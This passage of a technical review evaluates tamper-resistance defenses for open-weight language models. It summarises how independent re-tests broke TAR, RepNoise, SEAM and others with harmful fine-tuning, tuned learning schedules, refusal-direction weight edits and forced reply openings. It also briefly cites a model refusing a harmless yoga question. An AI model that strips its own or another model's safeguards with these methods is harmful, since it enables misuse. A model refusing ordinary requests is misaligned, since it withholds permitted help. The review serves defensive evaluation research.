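| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

A rough correction for guessing makes these scores easier to interpret. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is

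k + (1 − k)/4

On the questions without known shortcuts, k is 24% for the unfiltered model (which scored 43.2%) and 13% for the strongly filtered model (34.7%). On the cloze version, k falls from 15% to zero. The filter therefore removed most of the measurable knowledge, but the unfiltered model had little to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the model passed 50% on the full test, and a stronger model might learn more from what the filter misses.

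They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to multiple-choice questions. Training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered for biology terms, raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points each. The gap between the models remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

### Attacks on the filtered models

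For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They made a second version with latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's activations to bring out unwanted answers and trains it to resist the disturbance. They left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train.

The main attack fine-tuned the models on the WMDP collection of specialist biology papers, including papers used to write the test questions. Two passes through the collection took 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. The team ran the attack four times, twice with full-parameter fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defenses.

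That result is an average over four runs at one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, so it does not show how the models would fare against the best available attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could recover more. They also accept that the number of steps is a weak barrier in itself, but expect good data to be harder to obtain. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

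The team repeated the attack with ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, and this milder test separated the two kinds of safeguard more clearly. The circuit-breaker models quickly regained their biology scores. The articles could have taught them little of the relevant biology, so the knowledge must have survived circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if there was little to recover. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

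The filtered models did worse against one attack that disturbs activations without changing the weights. The attack raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance, optimized on 32 other questions, helped the models pick answers using general tricks.

The team also had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of pretraining. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The team suggests that even false biology text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

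### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' processing of such text, so models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer.

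The combination also made the models more resistant to prompts containing solved examples and to attacks on their activations. But every model failed when the attacker first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract, because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstract provided information that filtering had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that has to look up the information offers limited help, because a person with the same search tool could find it directly. This argument is most convincing when one document plainly states the answer. A novice may find a set of technical papers but be unable to understand or combine them, and a capable model could help with that. The abstract test does not measure this kind of help, since each answer was in a single short text.

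### The 2026 re-test

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues attacked the strongly filtered model and a series of defended Llama models, several of which Che and colleagues had released. They trained each model on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on the other 255, stopping once it scored above 60%. The table gives the average number of training steps over three runs. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles activations on dangerous text, and NPO with SAM is the sharpness-aware method described earlier.

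| Model | Score before attack | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 48% | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 23 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 43 steps | 63 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| Strong filter | 41% | 48% after 510 steps | 126 steps |

At both rates, the filtered model took longer than any of the others. But 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000, and at six questions per step, the attack had not used all 1,020 questions even once. If a question and its options take about 150 tokens, the model had trained on roughly 113,000 tokens, about 1/2,700 of the amount in the original attack.

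Much of the difference probably comes from the training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, which contain the facts being tested but not the test's format, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself. Such questions teach a model what correct answers tend to look like, and some may overlap in content with the 255 held back. The undefended Llama model improved from 48% to 61% on questions it had not seen after 10 steps of training on just 60 questions, which cannot contain enough biology to explain the improvement.

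The filtered model's final score supports the same conclusion. It averaged 62%, well above the 52.8% that the unfiltered version scored on the full test before any attack. Recovering the filtered knowledge alone would not raise the score that much. The 255 test questions also came from the full WMDP set, not the stricter subset, so they presumably included some that a model can answer from the answer choices alone.

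The learning rate alone is a less likely explanation, because the original attack's 2 × 10⁻⁵ lies between the two rates in the table. But it does affect how the filtered model compares with the others. Rosati and colleagues found that even the unfiltered version of O'Brien and colleagues' model learns effectively only at rates of 10⁻⁵ or more, whereas Llama models learn at 10⁻⁶. The filtered model's slow progress at 10⁻⁵ may therefore be due more to how this model trains than to filtering. At 10⁻⁶, TAR had reached only 31% after 510 steps, and NPO with SAM had reached 46%, both lower than the filtered model at its own minimum rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, TAR took an average of 126 steps to pass 60%, the same as the filtered model at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

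By that comparison, filtering was not clearly more resistant than TAR. However, the minimum rate is only a rough way to match two models, and the filtered model began 12 points closer to the target. Llama-3.1-8B was also pretrained on about 27 times as many tokens as the filtered model, and a more broadly trained model may need fewer examples to learn a new subject or a new kind of test.

Rosati and colleagues suggest another explanation, that filtering may leave a model with obfuscated gradients, which point the optimizer in unhelpful directions even though it could reach a good solution. When they used larger batches and averaged the gradients of ten batches before each update, the filtered model passed 60% at the lower rate too, after around 200 steps. If they are right, some of the measured resistance would disappear once an attacker adjusted the training.

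The new settings may also have changed how much data the model was trained on. If each of the 200 steps was a full update, the model processed 32,000 examples, or about 31 passes through the questions, compared with three in the standard run. More training could then explain the result without unusual gradients. If each step was a single batch, the amount of data was about the same as in the standard run, and unusual gradients are a more plausible explanation.

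Neither experiment shows how much knowledge an attacker can restore, or how fast. A better test would train the filtered and unfiltered models on the same questions, then score both on the cloze version. If the filtered model caught up on multiple-choice questions but stayed near 25% on the cloze version, it would have learned how to answer the test without learning the biology. Until someone runs this test, the claim of resistance to 10,000 steps applies only to training on papers, and the 126-step result is weak evidence that dangerous knowledge returned.

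### Distillation and removable weights

Filtering requires a developer to pretrain a new model. Distillation instead starts from an existing model, called the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to imitate its outputs. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, the student minimizes

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when the two agree on every token. The teacher here is a model that has undergone unlearning. It may still hold the dangerous knowledge in its weights, but a student that starts from random weights learns only from the outputs. Whatever the teacher no longer expresses should not reach the student.

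According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea and reached conclusions similar to those of the filtering study, but used student models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps. It is therefore unknown whether the resistance would hold in a model large enough to be dangerous, or against a longer attack.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. By the 6 × N × D formula, training a student takes as much computation as pretraining a model of that size on the same number of tokens. Running a teacher of equal size over the same text adds another 2 × N × D, making the total one-third higher than ordinary pretraining. That is a lot of extra computation for a developer that has already trained the teacher, although a smaller student or fewer tokens would reduce it.

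A developer could also let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to weights that can be deleted. For example, the developer could reserve some weights during pretraining and let text labeled as dangerous change only those. The developer could then set those weights to zero in the public release and keep the complete version for trusted users, without training two separate models.

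An attacker can still retrain the weights that remain after the reserved ones are deleted. The amount of retraining needed to recover the dangerous knowledge depends on how much of that knowledge ended up in the remaining weights, either because the developer failed to label some dangerous text or because related science is useful for many other purposes. Shilov and colleagues (2025) propose a method of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Rosati and colleagues left it out of their re-test because there was no public model to attack, so the amount of retraining needed to undo it cannot yet be compared with the figures above.

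### Harms that need little knowledge

Removing knowledge from a model prevents a harm only when the harm depends on that knowledge. Writing threats or insults takes no specialist knowledge, and a model can piece together abusive language from ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues describe two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones.

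O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant. They suggest that a model may need to see some toxic text in training to recognize and avoid it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a developer can remove. Developers of open-weight models still depend mainly on trained refusal to prevent harassment, fraud and similar misuse.

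## Independent re-tests under stronger fine-tuning

The developers of a defense usually test it with a few learning rates, one training program, a fixed number of steps and a fixed way of asking the test questions. An attacker can change all of these. The defender must choose one set of weights before release, and the attacker examines those weights before choosing an attack. Defenders can train for longer too, but Zloczower and colleagues point out that this does not remove the attacker's advantage, because the attacker picks a training budget after the defender has finished.

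Independent researchers who re-test a defense act as attackers. They can vary anything its developers held fixed, and they have no stake in the defense, although some have a rival method to promote.

### Repeating the RepNoise and TAR attacks

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. They chose these defenses because the developers had clearly stated which attackers they aimed to stop and what would count as failure. The team attacked the developers' released model files, so mistakes in rebuilding the defenses could not have weakened them. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the defenses could withstand.

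Qi and colleagues first reproduced RepNoise's published scores using its inventors' code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. They changed only the order, shuffling the examples and running each attack five times. At the two higher of the three learning rates in RepNoise's main tests, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an attacked model without RepNoise. The published scores lay within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate for one ordering but understated what an attacker could achieve.

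TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues took three attacks from the TAR paper that try to recover biology knowledge and ran each five times. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP biology score to about 45%. Those results again fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score.

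The effect of repetition is easy to calculate. If a single run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run of the attack succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the defense will hold in 70% of single-run tests, but an attacker who runs the attack five times will succeed 83% of the time. The attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so a defense that stops 70% of runs only raises the average number needed from one to about 3.3.

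Qi and colleagues also replaced the inventors' training programs with the standard one from Hugging Face, which many people use and have improved. They kept the nominal settings the same, but the programs differed in details such as which tokens counted toward the loss. Against RepNoise, attacks using the standard program succeeded more consistently and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Against TAR, the standard program made the attacks more stable. Most attackers would presumably start with a standard program, so the inventors' programs had made the defenses look stronger than they would be in practice.

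### Changes of schedule, prompt and data

TAR did make some attacks harder. Qi and colleagues found that in the attacks that tended to fail, enormous gradients made the loss shoot up during the first few steps. They suspect that these gradients moved the weights far enough to break the model. If so, TAR protected the knowledge mainly by making training unstable, which SpecDef later did on purpose.

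An attacker can reduce instability by taking smaller steps at the start of training. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate more gradually than the inventors had and lowered it later in the run. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack reliably restored most of the biology score. Gradual warm-up is a common technique, and one of the inventors' own attacks had included a shorter version.

Another result required no tampering. WMDP is normally run by giving the model a bare question and checking which of the letters A to D has the highest probability of coming next. By this method, the first released TAR model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o and human readers find the chosen answer in the full reply, the score rose above 45%. The model had lost much of its ability to begin its reply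 with the right letter, but it still had a good deal of the knowledge. A corrected TAR model did not have this weakness, though it often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether the defenses had removed any information from the models. They argue that training a model on unrelated data should not restore information it has truly lost. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples. In one version, the examples gave the assistant an obedient persona, and in another they were ordinary instructions that earlier research had found especially damaging to safeguards. In both cases the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions.

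Fine-tuning the corrected TAR model only on its retain set, the text TAR's developers had used to preserve the model's other knowledge, also restored much of its biology score. This test is less decisive than the RepNoise test because it depends on the retain set containing no relevant biology. TAR's developers had found biology text in an earlier version of that data, so the result is strong evidence only if the attack used a clean version.

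Averaging the results across attacks also made TAR look more robust. Qi and colleagues note that 20 of the 28 attacks in the original biology tests used the same dataset with different training settings, and that only two used LoRA. Both LoRA attacks broke the defense, but they made up just 7% of the published average.

### How the inventors responded

Qi and colleagues consulted both teams while preparing their study to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly. The TAR team released its corrected model in October 2024 and asked them to test it. Most of the TAR failures described above occurred in that version.

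In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands, and they count 26 test attacks instead of 28. The smaller claim is easier to defend, since Qi and colleagues' attacks lasted 1,000 steps, but it still does not hold against LoRA in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests.

Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, now agrees with the critics. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues write that existing approaches "fail under systematic evaluation", citing their own experiments and work by Qi and colleagues.

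Qi and colleagues say that such defenses may still make tampering harder for some attackers, and that a safeguard which survives ordinary fine-tuning by honest users would be useful even if a determined attacker could remove it. They examined only two defenses, and tested TAR only on biology knowledge.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues set out to test many models in the same way. Earlier results were hard to compare because the developers of defenses had chosen their own measures. Of four well-known defenses, including TAR and Vaccine, no two had been evaluated with the same set of safety and ability tests.

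The 21 models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defenses' developers: TAR, circuit breakers, CRL, LAT, and ReFAT, which trains the model while simulating the removal of refusals. The nine attacks were two kinds of benign fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one that alters the model's internal representations without training it.

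For each pairing of a model and an attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. In these results, every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

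A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with techniques from jailbreak prompts, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, and its score averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it could change every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by using the simplest method.

Of the five defended models, only CRL and TAR showed any sign of protection. CRL reduced average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which might help an honest developer, but it did not change the average after malicious attacks. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers.

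TAR's low starting score also meant that the ability limit could not reliably separate attacks that preserved the model's ability from attacks that damaged it. The limit permits a 10% loss, which is only 1.8 points from a starting score of 18%. On the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, a score of 18% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. For a model starting at 45%, the permitted loss is 4.5 points, about twice the sampling error.

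Two further experiments support the general result. In the first, larger models were no safer. After a search of 30 settings, harmful LoRA training on 64 examples raised harmfulness to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. In the second, the team rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three base or chat models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

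These rebuilt defenses used the default settings from the original papers, which may not suit a new model. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for Booster and for a version of TAR, using a much milder attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. With Booster's default settings, Qwen3-8B and the Llama base model both scored 0.56 for harmfulness after that attack. Tuning reduced the score to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for the Llama model. It also lowered the TAR version's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength LoRA training, every version still scored at least 0.82. Better settings can therefore help a great deal when the attacker uses little harmful data, but they did not make either defense resistant to an attacker who trains on only harmful data.

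The benchmark covers only refusals, so it does not test defenses that remove knowledge. It also has a small independence problem because Stephen Casper, who took part in the project, is an inventor of LAT, though LAT failed along with the others.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They used the same attack throughout, so that a clever choice of method could not explain the results. They applied six defenses to each of Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta, and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

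Each attack used LoRA to fine-tune the model on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps of eight examples each. The team saved the model at 21 points during training and measured its harmfulness on 1,000 new prompts and its ability on 600 questions from four standard tests. They call the resulting plots cost curves because they show how harmful and capable a model an attacker gets for each amount of training.

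All 72 models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release, with StrongREJECT scores rising by 0.372 on average. The count is less damning than it sounds, because most defended models started near zero and even a tiny rise counts; the smallest was 0.022. The comparison with the undefended models is more informative. The defenses made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 after 3,375 steps at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528.

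The safeguards also did little to delay the rise in harmfulness. In most runs, it happened during the first pass through the data, over the same part of training as in the undefended model.

The table gives four examples at the highest learning rate, with ability as average accuracy on the four tests.

| Model and defense | Harmfulness | Ability, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
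| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3, VAA | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| Zephyr, VAA | never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

With Vaccine, the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make a model useless if someone trains it for harm, but the Zephyr model with CTRAP kept most of its ability. The defender did better with VAA on Qwen3, where the attacked model lost almost half its score.

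VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure. Harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at all three learning rates. But the defended model started with an ability score of 42.5%, more than a third lower than the undefended Zephyr's 66.4%. This makes it hard to tell how much of the resistance was specific to harmful requests, since a model that is worse at everything also gives less useful harmful answers.

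Zloczower and colleagues list several limits to their study. They used one random seed, one dataset and one training objective, and varied the length of training but not the number of different examples. They could not say whether VAA would hold against an even longer attack. They also rebuilt the defenses themselves, and had to adapt one, sharpness-aware unlearning, from removing biology knowledge to preventing harmful answers. They did take some care in rebuilding them, choosing settings for four of the six defenses by testing which gave the best combination of safety and ability.

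### The same defenses at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues instead varied the learning rate and counted the training steps each model needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology questions. The previous section used part of this experiment to compare filtered pretraining data with other methods. The full experiment covered ten earlier defenses, and the table adds RepNoise and the lower learning rates to the results already discussed. For models that did not pass 60%, the table gives the score at the end of the run.

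| Model | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| RepNoise | 47% after 510 steps | 40 steps | 33 steps |
| RMU | 56% after 510 steps | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO | 51% after 510 steps | 66 steps | 46 steps |
| TAR | 31% after 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR's score barely moved from its initial 29%, while the undefended model passed 60% in fewer than 100 steps. At the highest learning rate, TAR passed 60% in 66 steps, after training on only about 400 questions. RepNoise took 33 steps and the undefended model took 10.

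By the measure τ defined earlier, the smallest number of steps over all the attacks tried, TAR resisted for 66 steps in this test and the undefended model for 10. TAR therefore made the attack about six or seven times as long. The true ratio might be somewhat higher because, judging by the averages, the team checked scores only every ten steps, and the undefended model may have reached the target before the first check. But the undefended model also started at 48%, much closer to the target than TAR, which explains some of the difference.

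Rosati and colleagues report that TAR and RepNoise also failed against harmful fine-tuning, and that optimizers that adjust to the curvature of the loss undid the earlier defenses very easily. They were promoting SpecDef as a replacement, which gave them a reason to find fault with the older methods, but their results agree with those of Qi and colleagues, who were not proposing a defense of their own.

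### Why step counts shrink

A review of the field by Casper and colleagues, as reported by Hossain and colleagues, found that defenders often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best resistance that outside testers have measured is several hundred. For example, TAR's inventors first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke it within 1,000, and Rosati and colleagues needed 66. The resistance reported for the filtered model described in the previous section fell from 10,000 steps to 126.

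These step counts are not strictly comparable. Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR processed 32 or 64 examples per step, for a total of up to 64,000, while the 66-step attack used about 400 questions from the test itself. The step count therefore fell partly because the task was different, not only because the attack was better.

The counts can also be expected to fall because τ depends only on the fastest attack found, so further testing can never raise it. Any step count, whether from the inventor or an outsider, is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. The limit is closer to the truth when the testers have searched harder, so a figure of 500 steps from a thorough search is more informative than one of 5,000 from a handful of runs.

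### A sound test protocol

Testers need to search for the best attack settings separately for each pairing of an attack and a model, because the best settings for one pairing may fail on another. The learning rate matters most in the results above, but the search should also cover the schedule, the optimizer, the dataset and the choice between LoRA and full-parameter training. Qi and colleagues recommend using a well-tested training program and searching the whole range of attacks that the defense is supposed to resist. If that is too much work, they say, the developer should claim less. They also recommend attacks designed for the particular defense. They found their own attack on TAR by looking at its loss curve, and a blind search might have taken much longer.

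**Repeated runs with different seeds.** Qi and colleagues advise reporting the worst result across seeds, since the defender cannot control which seed an attacker uses. If five runs in a row fail, the true chance of success per run could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence), because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 consecutive failures. Repeating all 40 settings 29 times would require 1,160 runs for each attack on each model, so a practical compromise is to try every setting once and then repeat the few that came closest to success.

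Testers should plot harmfulness against the length of the attack, because a single score at the end of a run does not show whether the defense was about to fail. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on attacks that alter a model's inputs, where Carlini and colleagues advised testers to confirm that doubling the number of attack steps does not increase success. If harmfulness is still rising when the run ends, the tester has no basis for claiming resistance to longer attacks. Testers should run short attacks separately instead of reading their results from a longer run. An attack planned for 3,000 steps usually begins with very small ones, so the model saved at step 100 may be much less harmful than one trained with an attack planned for 100 steps. Testers should also report the length of each attack in tokens or computing operations as well as steps.

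Testers should set a minimum ability score for the model both before and after the attack. Limiting how much ability the model can lose during the attack stops testers from counting ruined models as successful attacks. But if the defense has already ruined the model, as TAR nearly did in the TamperBench tests, a limit relative to the defended model's own score means very little. If the limit is instead relative to the undefended model's score, a badly damaged model would fall below the minimum before the attack began, and the defense would pass automatically. Testers should therefore check that the released model keeps most of the undefended model's ability before attacking it. Qi and colleagues recommend a broad set of ability and safety tests for this check, because a defense can preserve one score while lowering others.

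**A re-test should also attack an undefended model.** This control shows whether the attack works, which matters because surviving a weak attack is not evidence of a good defense. It also provides a baseline for measuring protection. On Llama-3.1, the defended model's final StrongREJECT harmfulness score was 0.52, and the undefended model's was 0.528, so the defense made almost no difference. Without that baseline, 0.52 could be mistaken for partial resistance, because scores run up to 1.

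When a defense is supposed to remove knowledge, testers should also run two checks that Qi and colleagues used: asking the questions in several formats before any attack, and fine-tuning the model on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge comes back. Either check can quickly show that the knowledge is still there, but neither can prove that it is gone.

Developers of a defense can run all of these tests themselves, and some have started to. PATCHER, for example, reports that much of its protection disappeared at a higher attacker learning rate. Developers can also test a narrower claim, such as resistance to accidental damage from benign fine-tuning or from data with a small harmful share. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B suggests that a well-tuned defense might pass such a test, but passing would not justify presenting it as protection against someone who means to remove the safeguard.

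## Tests of tampering that needs no training

Most of the defenses described so far, including SEAM, SpecDef and TAR, interfere with gradient descent. But a person who holds the weights can also edit them by formula, prune them (delete some), compress them to lower numerical precision or merge them with another model's weights. They can also alter the activations while the model runs, or write the opening words of its reply. None of these methods requires a gradient step on harmful data, so a defense that relies on harmful gradients may never take effect.

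Weight edits were the most effective of these options in the tests below, and controlling the opening of a reply was usually less effective by itself. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that pruning can also remove refusals. The tests do not cover compression or merging.

### Refusal along a single direction

Researchers treat a token's activations, h, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of numbers, r, scaled to length 1. The dot product r · h measures how far h lies along that direction.

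*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

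Arditi and colleagues also built the change permanently into the weights, without training the model or showing it any harmful answers. With the standard system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), this edit succeeded on 78% to 84% of harmful requests for three Qwen models but only 4% to 23% for three Llama-2 models. Without that prompt, the Llama-2 rates were 61% to 80%. Someone running their own copy can leave the prompt out, so the rates without it are the relevant ones.

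A single direction only approximates how a model represents refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. But pushing the model's activations along any of them had a similar effect on how readily it refused.

### Attacks on SEAM and TAR

Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM and TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tried two attacks that need no training: editing the weights to weaken the refusal direction, and starting every reply with a fixed phrase. They tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as a success if any variant produced a harmful answer. They also measured the success rate of a single variant, which they had chosen in advance using separate requests. The table gives attack success rates.

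| Test and model | No attack | Fixed opening | Best of 96 edits | One preselected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | – |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 58% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 6% |
| AdvBench, undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | – |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 84% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% | 30% |
| HarmBench, undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | – |
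| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% | 40% |

SEAM offered little protection against a preselected edit, because its self-destruction depends on harmful training and the edit involves none. The edit lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the attacker kept a capable model.

TAR appears to have done better, especially on BeaverTails, where the preselected edit barely raised the success rate. Some of that resistance may come from general damage to the model, since it scored 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

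The paper's tables also give conflicting success rates for the full search against TAR on HarmBench, 33% in one and 77% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, because the preselected edit alone reached 40%, and a search that includes that edit should not do worse on the same requests. In a BeaverTails comparison with a different judge, the preselected edit succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, compared with a range of 79% to 98% across all the defended models and 99% for the undefended model.

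Counting the best of 96 attempts also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of answers as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, then 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%, of requests would count as successes even if no answer were harmful. Real mistakes probably cluster on the same requests, which would reduce this effect. The effect also cannot explain the 58% success rate against SEAM on BeaverTails, which took only one attempt per request.

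The fixed opening was more effective against smaller models. It raised the success rate against a small Qwen model with SEAM from 1% to 34%, which is higher than the undefended version's 27%. Against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, the edit alone reached 41%, the opening alone 20%, and the two together 80%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, reached a similar conclusion with three other models: a 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM model whose developers built safety into pretraining, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. One type of attack combined a malicious system prompt with a scripted opening, and the other removed refusal from the model's internal representations. The attacks substantially increased harmful responses. The study recommends that developers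 test models against tampering with prompts, representations and weights before release.

Some attacks of this kind are less effective. The one in Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench disturbs activations, and it did comparatively little to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Training refusals to survive removal

Defenders can simulate the loss of the refusal direction during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, developed such a method, ReFAT, mainly to stop jailbreak prompts. They had found that successful jailbreaks push activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the activations' usual position along it largely stopped the jailbreaks. ReFAT minimizes

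p L_refuse(h − r) + (1 − p) L_refuse(h) + L_helpful(h)

Here h − r stands for activations without the refusal direction, and p is the probability of removing that direction when the model processes a harmful request. L_refuse is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_helpful is low when it answers harmless ones well. The refusal direction changes as the model learns, so the defender recalculates it every four steps.

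In its developers' tests, ReFAT cut the success rate of refusal removal from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. The Llama model's MMLU score fell by less than a point. But the test attack closely resembled the one simulated in training.

Removing refusals by editing weights is commonly called abliteration. Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates several edits, selects the most damaging one and trains the original model so that the edited copy has a high harmful loss. Defenders can use ART alone or add it to another defense. The table gives the edit's success rate on BeaverTails without and with ART.

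| Existing defense | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% → 49% | 99% → 65% |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 98% → 78% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 83% → 67% |

Kuo and colleagues put ART's benefit at 10% to 20%, by which they appear to mean percentage points. That roughly matches the results when they added ART to SEAM or TAR, but the edit still worked more than half the time. ART alone made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none, and did not reduce the success of harmful fine-tuning on the Llama model.

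*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) takes a simpler approach, training models to give extended refusals that spread the refusal signal over many tokens. These models still refused more than 90% of the time after abliteration, while the refusal rates of ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. However, abliteration damaged the protected models' abilities more than those of ordinary models, and none of the protected models remained fully coherent.

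### Hiding the difference between harmful and harmless requests

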